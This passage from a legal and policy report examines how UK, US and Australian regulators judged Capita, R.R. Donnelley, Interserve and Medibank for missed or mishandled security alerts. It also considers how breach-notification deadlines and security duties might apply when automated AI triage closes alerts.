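A numerical limit on misses would be hard to enforce. Few organisations see enough real attacks to measure a low miss rate reliably, so most would have to use staged attacks and could pass by choosing easy ones. The limit would also need to specify whether it applied to single alerts or to whole intrusions.

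Analysts who see a wrong benign verdict often accept it, as they did in Microsoft's trial. A law that required an analyst to approve each closure could therefore add a lot of work and still let many of the same attacks through, particularly if one analyst had to approve thousands of closures a day.

A more practical rule would require organisations to test for missed attacks, review a random sample of closed alerts without showing reviewers the system's verdict, and report the results to a manager who can change the system. None of the six sets of rules requires all of this. DORA comes closest on testing, and Regulation 2024/2690 comes closest on independent review and accountability for the remaining risk.

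## How have regulators judged organisations that missed or ignored alerts?

Regulators have mostly judged an organisation's overall arrangements for handling alerts, including how many analysts it had, how it decided what to escalate, whether it met its own response targets and how closely it supervised its contractors. The four main cases here involve Interserve, a British construction group; R.R. Donnelley, a US business communications company; Capita, a British outsourcing company; and Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The published documents don't show that an AI system closed the decisive alert in any of them. Interserve's case comes closest, because its antivirus software reported removing an infection and the company didn't investigate.

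| Company | Who or what handled the alert first | What happened next | Time lost | Legal standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interserve | Antivirus software | Nobody checked that all the malware was gone | 31 days | Appropriate security measures | £4.4 million penalty |
| Donnelley | An outside provider | Staff read three alerts but left infected computers connected | 24 days | Accounting and disclosure controls | $2.125 million settlement |
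| Capita | Its own SOC | The SOC isolated the computer late | 58 hours | Appropriate security measures | £14 million penalty |
| Medibank | Its own team and a provider | Allegedly no proper triage | About 48 days | Reasonable steps to protect data | Still in court in February 2026 |

### A high-priority alert that waited 58 hours

Capita administers pensions and provides other services for companies and public bodies. On 22 March 2023 an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reconstructed the attack. The main events, from the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), were:

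- **22 March, 08:00:** Detection software raises an alert with the second-highest priority, eight minutes after the download.
- **22 March, 12:21:** The intruder logs in with an account that has administrator rights across the network.
- **23 March, 13:06:** The software detects malware collecting saved passwords on the first computer.
- **24 March, 18:07:** The SOC isolates that computer.
- **29 March, 17:26:** The intruder begins to copy data out of the network.
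- **31 March:** The intruder deploys ransomware, and Capita reports the attack to the ICO.

The intruder stole data on 6,656,037 people. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it missed that target by more than 57 hours for this one.

UK data protection law requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that Capita's security operations centre (SOC) often had only one analyst per shift. From November 2022 to March 2023, the SOC met its one-hour target for only 19% to 29% of high-priority alerts each month. Capita said the SOC had been unusually busy. High-priority alerts did double in March, but the SOC had done even worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts.

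Capita also objected that the target was internal and deliberately ambitious, so a regulator should not enforce it. The ICO answered that it had to assess a company's own measures as well as industry practice. It compared Capita's target with the targets of 16 other SOC services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or four at the latest, would probably have contained the attack. The evidence is strong for one hour but weaker for four, which would have left only 21 minutes before the intruder logged in as an administrator. The intruder may also have obtained the administrator's password earlier.

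Capita and the ICO also disagreed about what the software had done by itself. Capita said the software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO noted that Capita hadn't mentioned this in earlier answers, though *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the ICO, refers to "some immediate automated action". The process had still run long enough to download two more hacking tools, and a person still had to isolate the computer.

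The ICO's most relevant finding for automated triage is that the software should have raised the alert to top priority once it identified those two tools, which often precede ransomware. The ICO treated the lack of an automatic increase as a breach of the security duty. A higher priority might well have helped, because no other top-priority alerts were open at the time. But Capita had missed its targets at every priority level for months, so a fast response was far from certain.

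The ICO first proposed penalties of £45 million and settled for £14 million. The penalty covers both the slow response and the weak controls that let the intruder move from one computer to others. The ICO didn't divide it between the two failings, so how much was for the slow response is unknown.

### Alerts that an outside provider screened

At Donnelley, an outside security provider reviewed alerts first and passed some to the company's staff. On 29 November 2021, detection software began to report malware on the network. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of R.R. Donnelley & Sons Co* (2024), the provider escalated three alerts. It noted signs of similar activity on several computers and linked to an article connecting the malware with ransomware. Donnelley's staff reviewed the alerts but, partly because they relied on the provider, did not disconnect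 the infected computers or investigate.

The provider escalated three alerts to Donnelley but held back at least 20 others about the same activity, including some about a compromised domain controller, the server that manages logins. Its recall was therefore at most 13% (3 of 23) when measured by alerts. A test that counts an intrusion as caught after one escalation would still score this as a success. Such a test can make triage look better than it is, because the alerts the provider held back would have shown Donnelley how far the intruder had got.

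Donnelley began to respond actively on 23 December, after a company with shared access to its network warned its security chief. The intruder had installed encryption software and stolen 70 gigabytes of data, including data from 29 clients. The SEC criticised four things:

- Donnelley's contract and communications with the provider didn't set sufficient priorities or procedures for escalating alerts.
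- Donnelley had no sufficient way to check whether the provider followed its instructions.
- The employees who received escalated alerts had too many other duties to deal with them properly.
- Internal policies didn't make clear who was responsible or which alerts came first.

Donnelley paid $2.125 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC applied two rules for public companies. One requires controls that bring relevant information to the people who decide what to disclose to investors. The other requires "internal accounting controls" to give reasonable assurance that people can access company assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC counted Donnelley's computer systems as assets.

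Two SEC commissioners disagreed with that last step. In *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!*, Peirce and Uyeda (2024) traced the wording to a 1973 auditing standard about business transactions. They argued that it covers assets that transactions dispose of, such as cash, and not the computers that process the transactions. They warned that the SEC's reading would let it punish any cybersecurity practice it disliked, and objected that the SEC was punishing the victim of a crime. Their dissent didn't address the disclosure rule.

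The commissioners' argument has since gained support. The law firm Patterson Belknap noted that the SEC had made the same kind of claim against the software company SolarWinds. A federal court in New York dismissed that claim in July 2024, a month after the Donnelley settlement, holding that the provision concerns financial accounting. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Donnelley is still a useful description of poor supervision, but it is weak authority for treating a missed alert as an accounting violation.

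### Responsibility for providers

The Australian privacy regulator (OAIC) makes a similar complaint about Medibank. According to the OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), an intruder logged in remotely with a contractor's stolen password, and the login didn't require a second proof of identity. On about 24 and 25 August 2022, detection software sent alerts to a security team's email address. The OAIC alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly triaged or escalated these alerts, or further ones over the following weeks.

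Medibank's team triaged a high-severity incident on 11 October, but the company didn't learn until at least 16 October that the intruder had taken customer data. The intruder copied about 520 gigabytes, and the regulator says the failings affected the privacy of 9.7 million people. Australian law requires "reasonable steps" to protect personal information. The case was still before the Federal Court in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security* (2026), so these claims were then allegations.

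The Federal Court of Australia has decided two other cases in the country. In 2025 it ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million, partly for late notification of an attack. According to the law firm Allens, the company relied on a consultant's initial assessment of the attack and didn't notify the regulator, even after the government's cybersecurity centre had contacted it. In 2026 the court ordered the investment firm FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million. Mondaq's *Australian Securities And Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* lists "insufficient monitoring of security alerts" among several failings.

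Donnelley and Australian Clinical Labs therefore remained responsible even though they had hired providers. Providers can also be liable. A Capita subsidiary that processed pension data for clients bore £6 million of the £14 million fine. A company that runs a SOC may also process personal data from its clients' logs, but its own security duty may not cover everything on a client's network. The SEC's order against Donnelley imposed nothing on the provider that had held back the 20 alerts, so a client may have only its contract to rely on.

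### Software that reported success

An Interserve employee opened a phishing email on 1 April 2020. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* describes how antivirus software removed some of the resulting files and reported that it had succeeded. Because of that report, Interserve's security team didn't investigate. The intruder still had access to the computer and compromised a server two days later. By 2 May the intruder had compromised 283 systems, uninstalled the antivirus software and encrypted personal data about up to 113,000 current and former employees.

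The ICO found that Interserve's failure to investigate contributed to a breach of its security duty. The ICO relied partly on the company's own standards, which called for a root-cause analysis of incidents and warned that other malware might remain. Successfully removing some files didn't establish the root cause or rule out other malware. Capita had a related problem three years later, when an antivirus scan found one computer clean although the intruder had already moved elsewhere in the network.

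The case is a limited precedent. The ICO listed seven failings, including outdated operating systems and too many administrator accounts, and accepted that none of them alone necessarily caused the attack or justified a fine. The antivirus software also reported only that it had removed malware, whereas a triage agent that closes an alert may have concluded that there was never an attack.

### Which criticisms would apply to automated triage?

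None of these cases was about AI triage, so this part is inference from the regulators' reasoning.

The criticism of escalation rules probably applies most directly to AI systems that downgrade alerts. The ICO has already held a company responsible for the severity its software gave an alert. If failing to raise severity automatically can breach the security duty, wrongly lowering it could too. Donnelley should have set priorities for its provider, and a company would similarly need to explain why its software could downgrade such an alert.

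Wrongly closing one alert would probably not be enough for a penalty. Capita had missed its targets for months, and the ICO counted seven separate failings at Interserve. Mondaq reports that the court in the FIIG case said adequate cybersecurity doesn't mean perfection. A company that had tested its triage, reviewed a sample of closures and acted on the results would have a reasonable defence. Evidence that it knew of repeated misses and did nothing would weaken that defence considerably.

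Software could solve much of the staffing problem. The ICO criticised Capita for checking incidents manually and suggested that such a company might be expected to automate more. An AI agent could have isolated the first compromised computer within minutes. But regulators would still criticise a company for understaffing if it cut so many staff that nobody had time for the alerts its software escalated. Lack of time for escalated alerts was part of the problem at Donnelley.

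Response-time targets are poorly suited to AI triage. Software that closed Capita's alert at 08:01 would have met the one-hour target without stopping the intruder. A better target would combine speed with the share of staged attacks that triage misses. Companies might hesitate to set an ambitious target, since the ICO used Capita's own target against it. The comparison with 16 other services reduces that risk, because a company that missed an unusually strict target could show that it still did better than its peers. There is no similar set of miss rates for comparing AI triage systems.

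The criticism of poor supervision applies to software whether the company or a provider runs it. Donnelley relied partly on its provider and Interserve on its antivirus software, and regulators expected both companies to check. That probably doesn't mean checking every alert the tool closes, but a company must know when the tool is likely to be wrong and review enough of its work to notice mistakes. It should also investigate a clear sign of an intrusion even if the tool reports that it has dealt with the problem.

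### When is an organisation "aware" of a breach?

A security duty concerns how well a company looks for attacks. Reporting deadlines start later, and the starting point differs between laws.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, say that an organisation is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, but it should begin promptly. If a provider processes the data for a client, the client generally becomes aware once the provider tells it about the breach.

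The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive doesn't define awareness. An incident can be significant if it could cause severe disruption or financial loss, so an organisation may have to report a compromised domain controller before an intruder has stolen or encrypted anything.

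Since December 2023, US securities rules have required a public company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The attack on Donnelley happened before this requirement existed.

Under Australian privacy law, an organisation that has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must assess it, normally within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe the breach happened, it must notify the regulator as soon as practicable. The Federal Court of Australia found that Australian Clinical Labs broke both duties. Under these rules, a single alert may justify an investigation long before it justifies a report.

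### An alert that software closed

Suppose software closes an alert at 08:00 on Monday 5 October 2026. At 10:00 on Tuesday 13 October, an analyst confirms that the alert came from an intruder who stole personal data, and the company immediately decides that the incident is significant and material. The table shows the deadlines under two interpretations of when the company knew of the intrusion.

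| Rule | If the analyst's finding starts the clock | If the software's closure starts it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR report | Friday 16 October, 10:00 | Thursday 8 October, 08:00 |
| NIS2 early warning | Wednesday 14 October, 10:00 | Tuesday 6 October, 08:00 |
| US securities disclosure | Monday 19 October | No deadline, because nobody had decided that the incident was material |

On the second reading, both European deadlines would have passed before anyone at the company knew of the attack.

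There is still an argument for treating the software's detection of an attack as the company's awareness of it. The company chose the software to examine alerts in place of its analysts and held all the evidence. If only a person's knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadlines by removing people from triage. The argument is strongest if the software's record identifies an attack, for instance if an agent wrote that an intruder had probably stolen a customer database but a faulty rule then closed the alert. A regulator could then reasonably say that the company had the required certainty and failed to pass the information on.

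Usually, though, the software has classified the alert as harmless, so neither its output nor any person's assessment has established a breach with a reasonable degree of certainty. Treating every such alert as knowledge of a breach would also make little sense when nearly all of them are harmless.

The two UK cases fit this view. The ICO treated Capita as aware of its breach from 31 March 2023, nine days after the first alert. A 72-hour deadline counted from that alert would have expired on 25 March, four days before the intruder began copying data out. The ICO also accepted that Interserve had reported its breach in time on 5 May 2020, three days after it found the ransomware message and more than a month after its antivirus software had detected malware. Neither case settles the question, because the ICO didn't discuss whether the earlier alerts could have started the 72-hour period.

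The best reading is that a benign verdict from software doesn't normally make an organisation aware of a breach, but it doesn't excuse poor detection. A company could meet its reporting deadline and still be penalised for a triage system that delayed discovery, just as Capita and Interserve were penalised for slow or missing responses. Once new evidence casts doubt on the decision to close an alert, the company should investigate at once. If it leaves the reopened alert in a queue for a week, a regulator may well decide that it should have known about the breach sooner.

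### Why AI cases may stay invisible

None of these four cases includes an AI verdict, but that is weak evidence that AI systems don't close decisive alerts, because penalties take a long time. The regulators' decisions on Interserve, Donnelley and Capita each came about two and a half years after the company discovered the attack. At that pace, a penalty for an attack discovered in mid-2026 would come around the end of 2028.

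Published decisions also leave out technical details. The OAIC blacked out the names of Medibank's detection software and service provider, and the ICO removed parts of its findings about Capita's SOC. The SEC didn't explain how Donnelley's provider chose which alerts to hold back. An analyst may have read all 20 alerts, or a rule may have grouped them and ranked them low. In a settlement, the company has little reason to dispute such details in public.

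The best evidence is often in private investigation reports, which companies may be able to keep confidential as legal advice. Medibank tried to do this with three reports by the consultancy Deloitte, but an Australian appeal court rejected the attempt in 2026 because legal advice wasn't the reports' main purpose (HSF Kramer, *Commercial Litigation Update*, 2026).

Some companies may not know whether a person or a program dismissed an alert. If the triage system didn't record its searches and the logs have expired, investigators may learn only that the alert got no response. A regulator would then probably describe the failure as poor monitoring, as it would if nobody had read the alert.
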